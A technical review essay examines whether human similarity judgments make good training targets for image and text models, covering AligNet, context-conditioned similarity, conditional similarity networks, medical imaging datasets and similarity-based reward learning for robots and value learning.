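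### Agreement at three levels

To test the students, the team collected a new set of odd-one-out choices called *Levels*, which has three kinds of triplet. *Coarse* triplets show three different categories, *fine* triplets show three images from one category, and *class-boundary* triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The final data came from 473 people, with five judging each triplet. The team told participants that a choice could depend on meaning or appearance, but again did not specify which to use.

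The table gives average accuracy for seven students. The third column is a control in which the team skipped the first step, so the students learned from a teacher that was never fitted to human judgments.

| Triplets | Before retraining | Teacher without human judgments | AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coarse | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| fine | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
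| class boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

Scores improved most on coarse triplets, where individual networks started between 35% and 57% and ended between 66% and 69%. (The paper's main text gives 36% as the lowest starting score, but its detailed results include a slightly lower one.) The human judgments accounted for more than half of the average gain on coarse triplets, but only about a third of the gain on the other two kinds. We would expect this if the THINGS choices mostly record how people divide the world into broad categories.

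The team was surprised to see any improvement on fine triplets, because THINGS has only one image of each kind of object. One network, DINOv1, scored the same on them before and after retraining. On an older set of similarity ratings within single categories, AligNet helped with animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suggest this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles than items from those three categories.

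The retrained networks also predicted which triplets people found difficult. A network is uncertain when it gives the three pairs similar probabilities. For coarse triplets, the correlation between this uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterward. So one fixed set of similarities can predict both what people choose and how long they take to choose it.

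*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) later compared nine AligNet networks with their original versions and also found that agreement improved. Average accuracy on triplets rose from 48% to 58%. The networks also became better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, with the average correlation rising from 0.35 to 0.40. AligNet uses no brain recordings, so the second improvement suggests that the structure isn't just a product of the odd-one-out task.

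### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with one another

The coarse scores of 66% to 69% exceed the 62% agreement among people because the two figures measure different things. For the human figure, the team checked whether one person's answer to each triplet matched the majority of the other four. They scored the networks against the majority of all five. Individual answers include quirks and lapses, so a network can do better than most individuals by predicting the most popular answer.

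Suppose that for every triplet 70% of people would choose one image and 30% would choose another. If we break ties at random, one person would agree with the majority of four others 61% of the time, which is close to the actual figure. A new person scored as the networks were, against the majority of five people, would get 63%. A model that always chose the more popular image would get 84%.

In this example, a score of 68% is therefore better than a typical person's but well below the best possible score of 84%. Real triplets vary in difficulty and people can choose any of the three images, so the true maximum could be higher or lower. Either way, the comparison with the human figure doesn't show that the networks have learned everything people agree on.

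It also doesn't measure sensitivity to context. A network that always compares images by kind could score higher than most people and still mispredict the judgments of everyone who was comparing them by colour.

### How much of the practical gain comes from people

One of the main tests of usefulness was one-shot classification, in which the researchers froze a network and fitted a simple classifier to its embeddings of one labelled image from each class. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten data sets. The largest gain was for DINOv2 on pet breeds, where accuracy rose by a factor of 2.7.

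Most of this improvement did not depend on human judgments. According to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, students of the unadjusted teacher achieved nearly the same one-shot accuracy as AligNet students, and the differences between these two groups were much smaller than those between AligNet networks and their original versions. Even without the human judgments, learning from a strong network and well-chosen triplets seems to be enough for most of the gain. Adding the judgments helped in 80 of 110 further comparisons, where 55 would be expected by chance, and the average effect was small but statistically reliable (*p* < 0.01).

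The comparison with the unadjusted teacher is the most important result for deciding whether human similarity is a good target, because only this control shows what people's judgments contributed. For one-shot classification, they helped a little. The comparison with the original networks shows that AligNet is a useful training method.

The networks also became more reliable on unusual images. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, rose for all the models in the main comparison, by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. In the BREEDS tests, a classifier learns a category such as "dog" from some breeds and then has to recognise dogs of other breeds. AligNet improved every network's results on all four BREEDS tests.

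AligNet training probably helps on BREEDS because BREEDS tests broad categories. The team also trained a network from random weights using only AligNet triplets. On two of the BREEDS tests, this network did as well as students pretrained on large image collections. On one-shot ImageNet classification, it reached only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. A network can learn most of what it needs to group dog breeds together from a fixed similarity structure, but not enough to recognise 1,000 separate classes from one example of each.

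Other results showed little or no benefit:

- SigLIP networks became slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renditions such as sketches and sculptures.
- SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, still gained in most one-shot and BREEDS tests, but its results on unusual versions of ImageNet barely changed or got worse.
- Judgments of small distorted image patches changed very little. DINOv1 became reliably worse on one of the two groups of distortions.

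The pattern for SigLIP2 matters for newer models. Networks that started with weaker scores generally gained more, so the benefit of AligNet may shrink as networks improve. Two language models that accept images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55% and 61% on coarse triplets, below every AligNet student, but they date from 2025 and current models could do better.

### Which similarity the networks learned

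Retraining with AligNet generally moved images from the same narrow category closest together, and moved images from different broad categories, such as an owl and a truck, apart. For example, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruit that shared their texture, colour or background before retraining, and near other animals afterwards.

In another experiment, the researchers compared AligNet with the control that used the unadjusted teacher. They picked the 200 pairs of images whose similarity differed most between the two versions of a network. The images in each pair belonged to the same category but could differ in style, for instance with one in colour and the other in black and white. Forty-nine people rated the pairs from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet similarities and −0.12 with the control's. Every participant gave higher ratings on average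 to the pairs that were more similar under AligNet.

This is strong evidence that the human judgments improved the network's representation of content. But participants were told to rate content and ignore superficial visual features, so the experiment tested similarity in only one respect, and that respect suits AligNet. Someone looking for photographs with a matching style would want a colour picture and a black-and-white picture of the same animal to be far apart. If participants rated the same 200 pairs for style, the control might do better.

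A result from a different kind of training also suggests that the target consists largely of broad categories. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* used no similarity judgments in training. The researchers divided the ImageNet photographs into a few large groups along the main directions of variation in an existing network's embeddings, and used these groups as training labels. Eight groups, or three bits of information per label, were enough for networks to match human similarity judgments better than networks trained on 1,000 classes. The coarsely trained networks also matched them better than every other model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3.

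Training on groups this broad probably wouldn't teach a network everything people know about which objects are alike. More likely, the overall match with the THINGS map depends heavily on a few large divisions, as the earlier comparison of tools and reptiles suggested. This also helps explain why a fixed target works as well as it does, since whether two things are both animals seldom depends on the other options in view and is useful to know for many purposes.

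### Predicting how people learn a new category

If AligNet-style training made networks more human-like in general, the networks should also better predict what people do when a task gives them a goal. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested this with networks that earlier methods had adjusted to be more like people. Those methods included AligNet's 2023 predecessor, but not AligNet itself.

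In the first task, 91 people saw 120 photographs of objects, one at a time, and gave each as a gift to one of two dinosaurs. The dinosaurs liked different things, and people had to work out the rule from feedback. Depending on the person, the rule was based on how metallic the object was, how closely it was related to food, or how closely it was related to animals. In the second task, 82 people chose between two photographs 60 times, and one of the same three properties determined how many points each photograph was worth. No photograph appeared twice, so people had to generalise.

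For each network, the researchers fitted a simple linear model to the embeddings of the photographs a person had already seen, and used it to predict the right answer for the next one. They then checked how well these predictions explained the person's actual choices, using

*R*² = 1 − (loss of the model) / (loss of random guessing)

where the loss is the negative log probability of the choices. A score of 0 is no better than guessing.

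Demircan and colleagues compared three sets of human-aligned networks with their original versions. The first set was aligned using judgments about which parts of an image matter, the second using similarity judgments of synthetic images, and the third using the 2023 method based on THINGS. None consistently predicted people's choices better than the originals did. But the first and third were, on average, more accurate on the tasks themselves, so the adjusted embeddings often made the rule easier to learn.

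The 2023 method failed even though the test should have favoured it. The photographs came from the THINGS collection, and the three rules were dimensions of a 49-dimension map that Hebart, Zheng and colleagues had fitted to odd-one-out choices in 2020. In the first task, 16 of the study's 86 representations predicted people's behaviour better than even that map did, and 14 of those were CLIP models.

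A likely reason is that the linear model learns its own weights for each task. Someone who discovers that a dinosaur likes metal objects can ignore whether the objects are animals or food, and a linear model can do the same with any embedding that represents metal. The objects' original similarity then matters less. On this reading, matching people's answers to an open question about similarity need not help predict their answers to a more specific question, even if the similarity judgments were right.

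AligNet changes the whole network, so it could do better than its predecessor, but these experiments don't show whether it would. However, it learns from the same open question, and its creators acknowledge that their models "neither account for context in similarity judgments nor higher-order relations". They also note that representations may vary between individuals and cultures. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of the limitation on context in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, where using a context image improved predictions even for AligNet networks.

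### Using the fixed target as a starting point

AligNet gives people building general image models a good reason to train on one similarity structure. Someone searching a photo library for animals, or teaching a model a new category from a few pictures, will usually benefit if animals are close together in the model's representation. The structure can be wrong for some questions and still produce these gains, as long as it is better on average than the network's earlier one, which was often poor.

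The case for treating the same structure as correct for every similarity question is much weaker. None of the AligNet tests asked people to compare the same images in two respects and checked whether one set of similarities could predict both sets of answers. The people who rated the 200 pairs for content could rate them again for style or colour, which would be an easy way to measure how much accuracy the network loses by relying on one structure.

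Researchers should also check what the retrained embeddings still contain. They could fit a simple classifier to predict an image's main colour, background or style from its embedding, before and after AligNet. If the classifier is equally accurate on both embeddings, the new one still contains the information, and a model can give it more weight when a user asks about colour. If accuracy is much lower after AligNet, a stronger penalty on weight changes may help, or the builder can keep the original embedding alongside the new one.

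## A model whose similarities change with a context image

An AligNet network gives two photographs the same similarity regardless of what other images are shown. Born and colleagues kept the embeddings from such networks but let another image, the context, change how their model compares them. This model predicts people's choices better than a fixed map does, although the experiment doesn't show that the similarities themselves have to change.

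### How a deer changes the odd one out

Given photographs of a horse-drawn cart, a canoe and a dog without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. When the context is a photograph of a deer, it picks the canoe because the dog and the cart's horse are both animals. The human answer was also the canoe.

The model first applies one linear map, the same in every context, to each image's embedding and scales the result to a length of 1. If *x_i* and *x_j* are the resulting vectors for images *i* and *j*, their similarity in context *c* is

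*s*(*i*, *j* | *c*) = *x_i*ᵀ *A_c* *x_j*

A single trainable layer computes the square matrix *A_c* from the context image's embedding. If *A_c* is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine. If it has other positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, those numbers work like attention weights. Nonzero numbers off the diagonal also let the model stretch the space in directions that aren't parallel to its axes, whereas Born and colleagues note that people seem to shift attention only between certain fixed dimensions.

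In a toy version with two dimensions, animal and vehicle, let the dog be (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the deer produces a matrix with 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal.

| Context | Cart and dog | Cart and canoe | Dog and canoe | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | dog |
| deer | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | canoe |

A softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities, as in the earlier odd-one-out models. The deer raises the probability that the canoe is the odd one out from 36% to 57%.

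Training minimises the negative log probability of the human answers plus two penalties:

λ₁‖*W* − *I*‖² + λ₂ × average of ‖*A_c* − *I*‖²

Here *W* is the matrix of the fixed map and *I* is the identity. The penalties discourage the model from moving far from the original network's similarities. It can't match them exactly, because the team built *A_c* from a matrix with only 16 or 32 rows. In any one context, similarity therefore depends on at most 32 combinations of the embedding's 768 numbers. Another context can use different combinations, so a property that doesn't affect similarity when the context image shows a deer can still affect it when the image shows a boat.

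### From two choices among eight to an odd one out

The human answers come from Roads and Love (2020), *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*. Each trial showed a query image surrounded by eight others, and people chose the two most similar to the query, in order. Nobody told them in what respect to compare the images. The full data set has 384,277 trials from 5,572 people and covers 50,000 photographs.

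Most random sets of nine photographs would have little in common, so people's choices would be close to arbitrary. Roads and Love therefore used the answers they already had to pick informative trials, mostly drawing the eight options from the 500 images nearest to the query on their current map. They also sometimes included a mirror image of the query among the options to check that people were paying attention.

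Born and colleagues turned each trial into up to six triplets. Each triplet contains the two images the person chose and one of the six they didn't, which counts as the odd one out. The query serves as the context. After removing triplets in which two images belonged to the same ImageNet class, they had about 1.0 million for training and 126,000 for testing.

This recasting assumes that two images similar to the query are also similar to each other. An example from Roads and Love shows how this assumption can fail. A beer bottle is like cigarettes because both are age-restricted, and like a soft drink because both are beverages. Suppose someone chooses the cigarettes and the soft drink over a carton of juice as most similar to the beer. The new triplet then records the juice as the odd one out, although most people would pair it with the soft drink. Born and colleagues acknowledge the assumption,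 but we can't tell from the original answers how often it is wrong.

### How much the context adds

The team tested three networks and an AligNet version of each. The table gives the percentage of test triplets that each model answered correctly, where guessing would score 33%. The last column gives the percentage-point gain from context, based on a paired comparison on the same triplets.

| Network | As given | With a better fixed map | With context | Gain from context |
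|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 | 8.9 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 | 9.2 |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 9.0 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 | 7.9 |
| ViT, AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 | 8.3 |

For the AligNet version of DINOv2, fitting a better fixed map added about 2 points and context added another 9. Across the six networks, context added about 8 to 9 points. For the original DINOv2 and SigLIP, subtracting the accuracies gives 6.7 and 10.0 points, which doesn't quite match the paired gains. The "up to 15%" improvement in the abstract is relative to the fixed map's score. A rise from 59.8% to 68.7% is 8.9 points, which is 14.9% of 59.8.

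Good fixed similarities still matter when a model can use context. The AligNet version of ViT scored 57.9% with no context and no further training, higher than the original ViT scored with both. Context added about as much to the AligNet networks as to the originals, so the gains from the two kinds of training roughly add up.

Only one person judged each trial, so it is hard to tell how close 68.7% is to the best possible score. To estimate a ceiling, Born and colleagues grouped trials with the same ImageNet classes, treated them as repeats, and averaged the share of the most common answer across groups. This estimate can be far too high when a group has few answers. With two answers per group, random guessing would produce a ceiling of 67%.

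### A fixed map that can see the query

The larger problem is that the fixed map doesn't take the query as input, even though the person's task was to find images like it. A model that does could use a much simpler rule and pick the image least similar to the query as the odd one out. In the toy example, a deer query at (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 to the dog, 0.6 to the cart and 0 to the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out without any change in the similarities.

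Results from Roads and Love suggest that this rule could do well. They fitted one fixed map to people's choices and split each trial into comparisons between two images, such as whether the first choice was closer to the query than an image the person didn't choose. The map ordered the two images correctly 80.7% of the time. To find the odd one out in one of the recast triplets, the map would have to place both chosen images closer to the query than the third. If it gets each of these comparisons right about 80.7% of the time, it gets both right at least 61% of the time, and about 65% if the errors are independent.

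That range includes the 68.7% that the model achieved with context. The comparison isn't exact, because Roads and Love scored their map on the data used to fit it, and Born and colleagues removed some triplets. Still, the gain of 8 to 9 points shows only that a model needs the query as input. It doesn't show that the query changes how similar the other images are. The researchers could settle this by training a fixed map to predict choices from each image's similarity to the query and testing it on the same triplets.

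They would also learn more by showing people the cart, dog and canoe beside a deer and again beside a sailing boat. If people pick a different odd one out each time, fixed similarities among the three images can't explain the change, as long as people are comparing the three with one another rather than just matching them to the context. The existing data contain few such repeats, because 50,000 images can form far more triplets than anyone could show twice.

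A photograph is also an ambiguous way to specify a context. The deer image might direct attention to animals, to the colour brown or to woodland, and it doesn't show whether the person wants to photograph the animal or keep it out of a garden. Born and colleagues list goals and recent experience as contexts for later work. Their model's similarities are symmetric in every context, a limitation they also mention, but this probably matters little because the asymmetry in ordinary ratings is so small.

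### Stating the respect in words

Ten years earlier, researchers were already training networks to compare the same images in several respects. *Conditional Similarity Networks*, by Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos (2016), describes a model that learns one embedding shared by all respects and a separate set of weights, or *mask*, for each. The main test used photographs of shoes, which the model had to compare by type, heel height, fastening, or intended wearer (men, women, boys or girls).

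| Model | Wrong answers on new triplets |
|---|---|
| one map for all four respects | 23.7% |
| a separate network for each respect | 11.4% |
| one embedding with four learned masks | 10.7% |

One map made more than twice as many errors as the masks did. Veit and colleagues also used each network's features to recognise shoe brands. Accuracy fell from 54.0% to 49.1% after training on the pooled triplets, but only to 53.7% after training with masks. Conflicting answers therefore damaged the network's features when the model couldn't tell which question each one belonged to. The triplets came from product labels, not human judgments, and the four respects were chosen to be different, so pooled human answers to one open question would probably conflict less.

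Masks work only for a fixed list of respects. In *Contextual Visual Similarity*, Wang, Kitani and Hebert (2016) let the user give examples instead. A user can ask for a match in colour without naming it by supplying a black dog, a black horse that should count as similar and a white dog that should not. *Learning Similarity Conditions Without Explicit Supervision* (2019) describes a model for data that doesn't record the respect. The model learns several masks and estimates which ones apply to each pair. This method could in principle be tried on the THINGS choices, though the masks it learns may not match what people had in mind.

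Recent models take the respect as ordinary text. The best human data for testing them come from *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026), which collected about a million odd-one-out votes on 24,342 triplets of generated images. Each triplet appears with about ten respects, such as lighting, pose or background, and five people judge each combination. A fixed measure has to pick the same odd one out for all ten, so this is a much more direct test than the recast triplets.

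When two people judged the same triplet in the same respect, they agreed 67.5% of the time. DreamSim, a fixed measure trained on other human judgments, agreed with a randomly chosen person 50.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without training on the new votes, reached 58.4%, and the team's own trained model came within 2.8 points of the human rate. DreamSim had no training on these votes, so part of its gap may come from unfamiliar images. Training a fixed measure on the same votes would show how much of the gap comes from ignoring the respect.

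As with the AligNet networks, a model that gives the most popular answer can agree with people more than they agree with one another, so 67.5% is not a ceiling, and the model may be able to improve by more than 2.8 points. The team also chose images that differ in several ways at once, so the results don't show how often everyday comparisons need to specify the respect in which things are being compared.

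### General similarity that leaks into the answer

Models often fail to ignore properties that are irrelevant to the requested comparison. When Wang and colleagues asked their model to compare pictures by the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as more similar to another picture of two ducks than to pictures of other paired objects. Similarly, *Focusing Condition* (Cheng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that on one set of tweets, a language model's embeddings for a specified property had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with its general-purpose embeddings of the same tweets.

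Cheng and colleagues reduced the overlap by hiding the stated respect from part of the network to get a general representation, then removing that representation from the specific one. The average score over seven data sets rose from 42.3 to 45.6 with the better of two versions. They chose the settings separately for each data set, so the gain might be smaller on a new one. An earlier method, *CASE* (2025), instead uses the stated respect when encoding the sentence, then subtracts the embedding of that respect.

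Removing all general similarity could make a model less like people. In the experiments with round objects, people's judgments of size still partly reflected what kind of objects they were. If people also find two pairs of ducks slightly more alike in number than a pair of ducks and a pair of cups, a model trained to match their judgments should do the same, but a model that has to count objects correctly should not. Researchers need to decide whether they want to match human judgments or count correctly before they treat the influence of general similarity as an error.

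### Medical images and trained eyes

Context can matter a great deal to similarity judgments in medicine, where two slides may look alike to a student and quite different to a pathologist. Daggett and colleagues found that models' performance varied widely with the context in which people rated medical and household images. They also concluded that performance alone may be a poor measure of representational alignment. This warning is sensible, because a context that produces simpler or more consistent ratings could raise a model's score without making the model more useful.

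A related project by the same group varies the range of images in an odd-one-out task. Del Sordo, Daggett and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging*, showed people three microscope images of tissue. In the narrow condition, all three had the same pathology. The intermediate condition mixed pathologies within one type of tissue, and the broad condition mixed both pathologies and tissue types. The database also contains answers and written reasons from three AI models.

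Del Sordo and colleagues report that these conditions shift perceived similarity, but their abstract doesn't give the size of the shift. A fixed map also predicts different choices when the third image changes, as in the tomato and milk example. The useful test is to fit a map to the broad triplets and see whether it predicts the narrow ones. If it fails only because the broad triplets never required fine distinctions, more detailed data would fix the problem. If the same pair must have different similarities in the two conditions to match people's choices, the model has to take context into account.

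Training can also change the judgments. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, people rated the similarity of pairs of skin lesions before and after learning to diagnose them. Ratings for two haemangiomas rose by 2.21 points on average, while those for two basal cell carcinomas fell by 0.37. The images were from the same categories both times, so to predict the change, a model would need information about the judge, which a context image doesn't provide.

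### Recording contexts and coping with new ones

A model can learn from context only if the data record the context accurately, and work on text shows that this can be difficult. *PoLi-RL* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sentences, one about a basketball player shooting from beyond the three-point line and the other about a player taking a free throw. The sentences are similar in the players' activity but not in the players' distance from the basket. On a standard set of such comparisons, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.48 for the paper's trained model and 0.44 for GPT-4o.

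Some of the shortfall comes from the ratings. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, checked 300 of them and judged 23% inaccurate. Some stated respects were also unclear. If one picture shows two dogs and another shows three, one judge may call the numbers similar because they are close, and another may call them different because they aren't equal. Rewriting the respects but keeping the training ratings left a model's correlation with corrected human ratings almost unchanged, at 0.69. Averaging the old training ratings with new ones from two language models raised the correlation to 0.74. Naming a respect isn't enough if judges interpret it differently or apply it carelessly.

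Conditioning also needs more computation and more parameters. In Born and colleagues' model, the layer that produces a 32-row context matrix has about 19 million weights, compared with 0.6 million in the fixed map. That model's image embeddings can stay the same in every context, but the retrieval version of Wang and colleagues' model has to encode every image again for each respect, so a library of 1.7 million photographs and ten respects needs 17 million embeddings. *CLAY* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the image embeddings fixed and using the text to change only the space in which the model compares them.

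The hardest requirement is handling a context that was not in the training data. Born and colleagues kept whole trials out of training, but the same photograph could be the context in both training and test trials. On average, each photograph was the query in nearly eight of the original trials, so most test contexts had probably also been contexts in training. A stricter test would reserve some query images, and then whole categories of them, for testing.

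Wang and colleagues tested their model on pictures from 17 image-editing and graphics systems that had contributed nothing to its training. On these pictures, the model was 10.0 points from human agreement and the best untrained model was 15.8 points away. The trained model's lead of 5.8 points was nearly as large as its 6.3-point lead on more familiar images. But both models were further from human agreement on the new pictures than on the familiar ones, where the trained model's gap was 2.8 points.

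## Similarity judgments used to learn what people want

A robot or assistant that works for someone needs a *reward function*, which scores how well each possible behaviour suits that person. People can teach it one by choosing between behaviours, but the system must also infer which properties of the behaviours explain their choices, and it may infer the wrong ones from only a few choices. Researchers have tried to supply the right properties in advance by asking people which behaviours are alike. Errors in these similarity judgments are more serious here than in image search, because a missing property can lead to a harmful action.

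### Robot movements that people call alike

In *SIRL* (similarity-based implicit representation learning), Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) learn what people want in two steps. People first watch three movements of a robot arm and pick the two most alike, and a network learns an embedding from their answers. The team then keeps the embedding fixed and learns each person's reward function on top of it. Someone may want a mug carried far from a laptop one day and close to it the next, but distance from the laptop matters both times. This resembles Nosofsky's account, in which positions stay fixed and only the weights change.

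If a person pairs movements *P* and *Q* and leaves out *N*, the first step minimises

max[*d*(*P*, *Q*) − *d*(*P*, *N*) + α, 0] + max[*d*(*Q*, *P*) − *d*(*Q*, *N*) + α, 0]

where *d* is the squared distance between embeddings and α is a margin. The loss is zero once *P* and *Q* are closer to each other than either is to *N*, by at least α. In the second step, people say which of two movements they prefer. The model's probability that someone prefers *A* to *B* is exp *R*(*A*) / [exp *R*(*A*) + exp *R*(*B*)], where *R* is the reward computed from the embedding.

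In simulation, a program made the similarity judgments by measuring four features of each movement, such as how close the arm passed to a laptop, and choosing the two movements whose features were closest. After 1,000 judgments, the embedding predicted the features and new preferences better than embeddings learned from preferences alone or from unlabelled movements. But every simulated preference was a weighted sum of the same four features, so the simulation didn't test what happens when someone cares about a fifth feature.

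Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. The embedding predicted the relevant features about twice as well as an untrained network. It also predicted preferences better, even for people whose similarity answers the team had left out (*p* = 0.04).

These judges compared movements with no particular goal, but the researchers had already told them which two features mattered (distance from the table and distance from the laptop) and given examples of possible preferences. Bobu and colleagues admit that they almost "engineered" how participants represented the task. Some participants still found it hard to trade one feature off against the other. The study shows that people can convey two features they have been told about, but it does not show that their answers to an open question would cover everything they might care about later.

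### Two deliveries and a promise

Suppose couriers *A* and *B* take the same road at the same speed and both arrive at 2 p.m. The shop had promised delivery by 3 p.m. to *A*'s customer and by noon to *B*'s, so *B* breaks a promise. Courier *C* drives slowly along back roads and breaks one too. If we score speed, route and promise-keeping as 1 or 0, *A* is (1, 1, 1), *B* is (1, 1, 0) and *C* is (0, 0, 0). A dispatcher considers only speed and route, and a moral judge only the promise.

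| Pair | Squared distance for the dispatcher | Squared distance for the moral judge |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, *B* | 0 | 1 |
| *B*, *C* | 2 | 0 |
| *A*, *C* | 2 | 1 |

The dispatcher pairs *A* with *B*, while the moral judge pairs *B* with *C*. With a margin of 1, an embedding of only speed and route has a loss of 0 on the dispatcher's answer and 4 on the moral judge's.

An embedding that also contains the promise has a loss of 0 on the dispatcher's answer too, so this triplet doesn't train the network to drop the promise. Other triplets do train it to drop the promise. For example, if the third courier instead keeps the promise and drives just as fast on a slightly different road, with a score of (1, 0.5, 1), the dispatcher still pairs *A* with *B*, and dropping the promise lowers the loss from 2.5 to 1.5.

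If *A* and *B* have the same embedding, every reward function that uses the embedding gives them the same score. The model's probability that a customer prefers *A* to *B* is then 0.5, even if every customer in the data preferred *A*. More preference data can't fix this unless training can change the embedding.

The moral judge's answers might not have helped either. *A* and *B* made identical journeys, so a network that takes only movements as input gives them the same output. The input must also include what the shop promised.

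Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, define alignment in a way that makes the problem clear. If *r* is the robot's representation of a situation and *h* is the person's, the robot's representation should minimise

min_*F* Σ ‖*F*ᵀ*r* − *h*‖² + λ dim(*r*)

where the sum covers all situations, *F* is a linear transformation and dim(*r*) is the number of dimensions. This is less strict than matching a table of similarities, because *F* can reweight the dimensions. But no *F* can recover the promise from speed and route. If the dispatcher is the only person the robot has to match, the second term even penalises it for representing the promise.

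### Human similarities and human values

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, applied the idea to moral judgments. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and asked 200 people to rate the similarity of pairs from 0 to 100. Each of the 1,225 pairs received more than 20 ratings. The researchers did not specify in what respect people should compare the actions, and they assumed that the order of the actions in a pair made no difference. Groups of 20 other people rated the actions on each of ten values, including morality, fairness and compassion.

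A simple learning program then chose actions and received their average human scores, with some noise, as feedback. It had 1,000 turns with 25 of the actions, followed by a test on the other 25 without feedback. It used a table of similarities to apply what it had learned about one action to others. In the version that the researchers analysed mathematically, the predicted scores for new actions are

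*K**ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*

where *y* contains the known scores, *K* the similarities among known actions, and *K** the similarities between known and new actions.

In the delivery example, suppose the program is given scores of 90 for *A* and 10 for *C*, and has to predict the score for *B*. In the dispatcher's table, *B* has a similarity of 0.9 to *A* and 0.1 to *C*. In the moral judge's table, these are reversed. *A* and *C* have a similarity of 0.1 in both tables. If we measure scores from the midpoint of 50, the formula predicts 86 for *B* with the dispatcher's table and 14 with the moral judge's. With the dispatcher's table, the program would break the promise because it predicts a high score. Avoiding such mistakes while learning is called *safe exploration*.

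Wynn and colleagues varied alignment in several ways, including simulations in which they corrupted more and more of a perfect similarity table. As they did, rewards fell and immoral actions became more common. But they had computed the perfect table from the actions' moral scores, so two actions counted as alike exactly when they were equally moral. The simulations show that similarities matching the moral scores help, but they don't show that people's answers to an open question would match those scores.

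In the tests with human ratings, the researchers used similarity tables from 20 language models, whose correlations with the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. For morality, models whose tables were closer to the human one earned more reward on new actions (a correlation of 0.63) and chose fewer actions that scored below 50 (−0.69). Blending each model's table with the human one also improved its results. This is better evidence of causation than the correlations, because the models differ in many ways besides their similarity tables.

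The evidence on safe exploration is mixed. For four of the ten values, including morality, the more aligned models chose slightly more low-scoring actions during learning, although they also earned more reward. Wynn and colleagues report that these extra actions scored just below the cutoff of 50 and that severely bad ones were much rarer.

The human table was also much more useful for some values than for others. As a control, the researchers used a table based on the number of characters in each description. The figures below are the average number of low-scoring choices in 1,000 turns with new actions.

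| Value | With human similarities | With similarities in length |
|---|---|---|
| fairness | 3 | 430 |
| morality | 18 | 438 |
| integrity | 32 | 552 |
| social status | 268 | 572 |
| compassion | 410 | 562 |

The actions came from a collection of scenarios about justice, so people may have been thinking about fairness when they rated similarity. That would explain why the table worked so well for fairness but much less well for compassion. Length is also a weak control. Comparing the open ratings with ratings of how similar the actions are in compassion would be more informative.

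Difficulty was an exception: models that matched human similarity judgments more closely were no better at predicting it for new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people vary too much in what they find difficult. Another possible explanation is that people weren't told in what respect to compare the actions, and two equally kind actions can differ greatly in how hard they are.

These results come from programs that relied entirely on a table. When nine chat models chose actions directly from the descriptions, most averaged less than one immoral action per run, and alignment correlated only weakly with reward (0.10). Current models would probably leave even less room for improvement on this test.

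*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) compares a model's internal activity when it applies different values in context. The similarity between two values' activity helped predict how training on one would affect the other. These predictions can be checked against the results of training, and they don't depend on people's open similarity judgments being correct.

### Adding what the first judgments left out

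Giving people a real goal is one way to collect more relevant judgments. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design signals for a robot that finds lost items. Participants could browse up to 100 videos, sounds or head movements at a time and try the ones that looked promising. The researchers treated two options that a participant had tried, or two they had ignored, as more alike than a tried option and an ignored one, and trained an embedding with the same kind of loss as SIRL. Trying an option took about 9 seconds, compared with 27 seconds to answer a direct question.

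In a test with 42 other people, versions of this method learned preferences best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Three of the seven methods compared were versions of it, so we would expect about six wins by chance. The method can also separate a frightened gesture from an excited one, although the robot's joints move in nearly the same way in both. But "alike" here means useful for the same purpose, much as in an ad hoc category, so the embedding may lack what another purpose requires.

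Other methods change the comparison after training. *GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to infer a person's intent from demonstrations, then compares new situations by that intent. It did better than fixed visual or language similarities on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects, although the language model sometimes inferred intents that were too broad or too narrow. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) keeps the same features but learns how context changes each feature's effect, so the angle of a cup can matter more in some situations than others.

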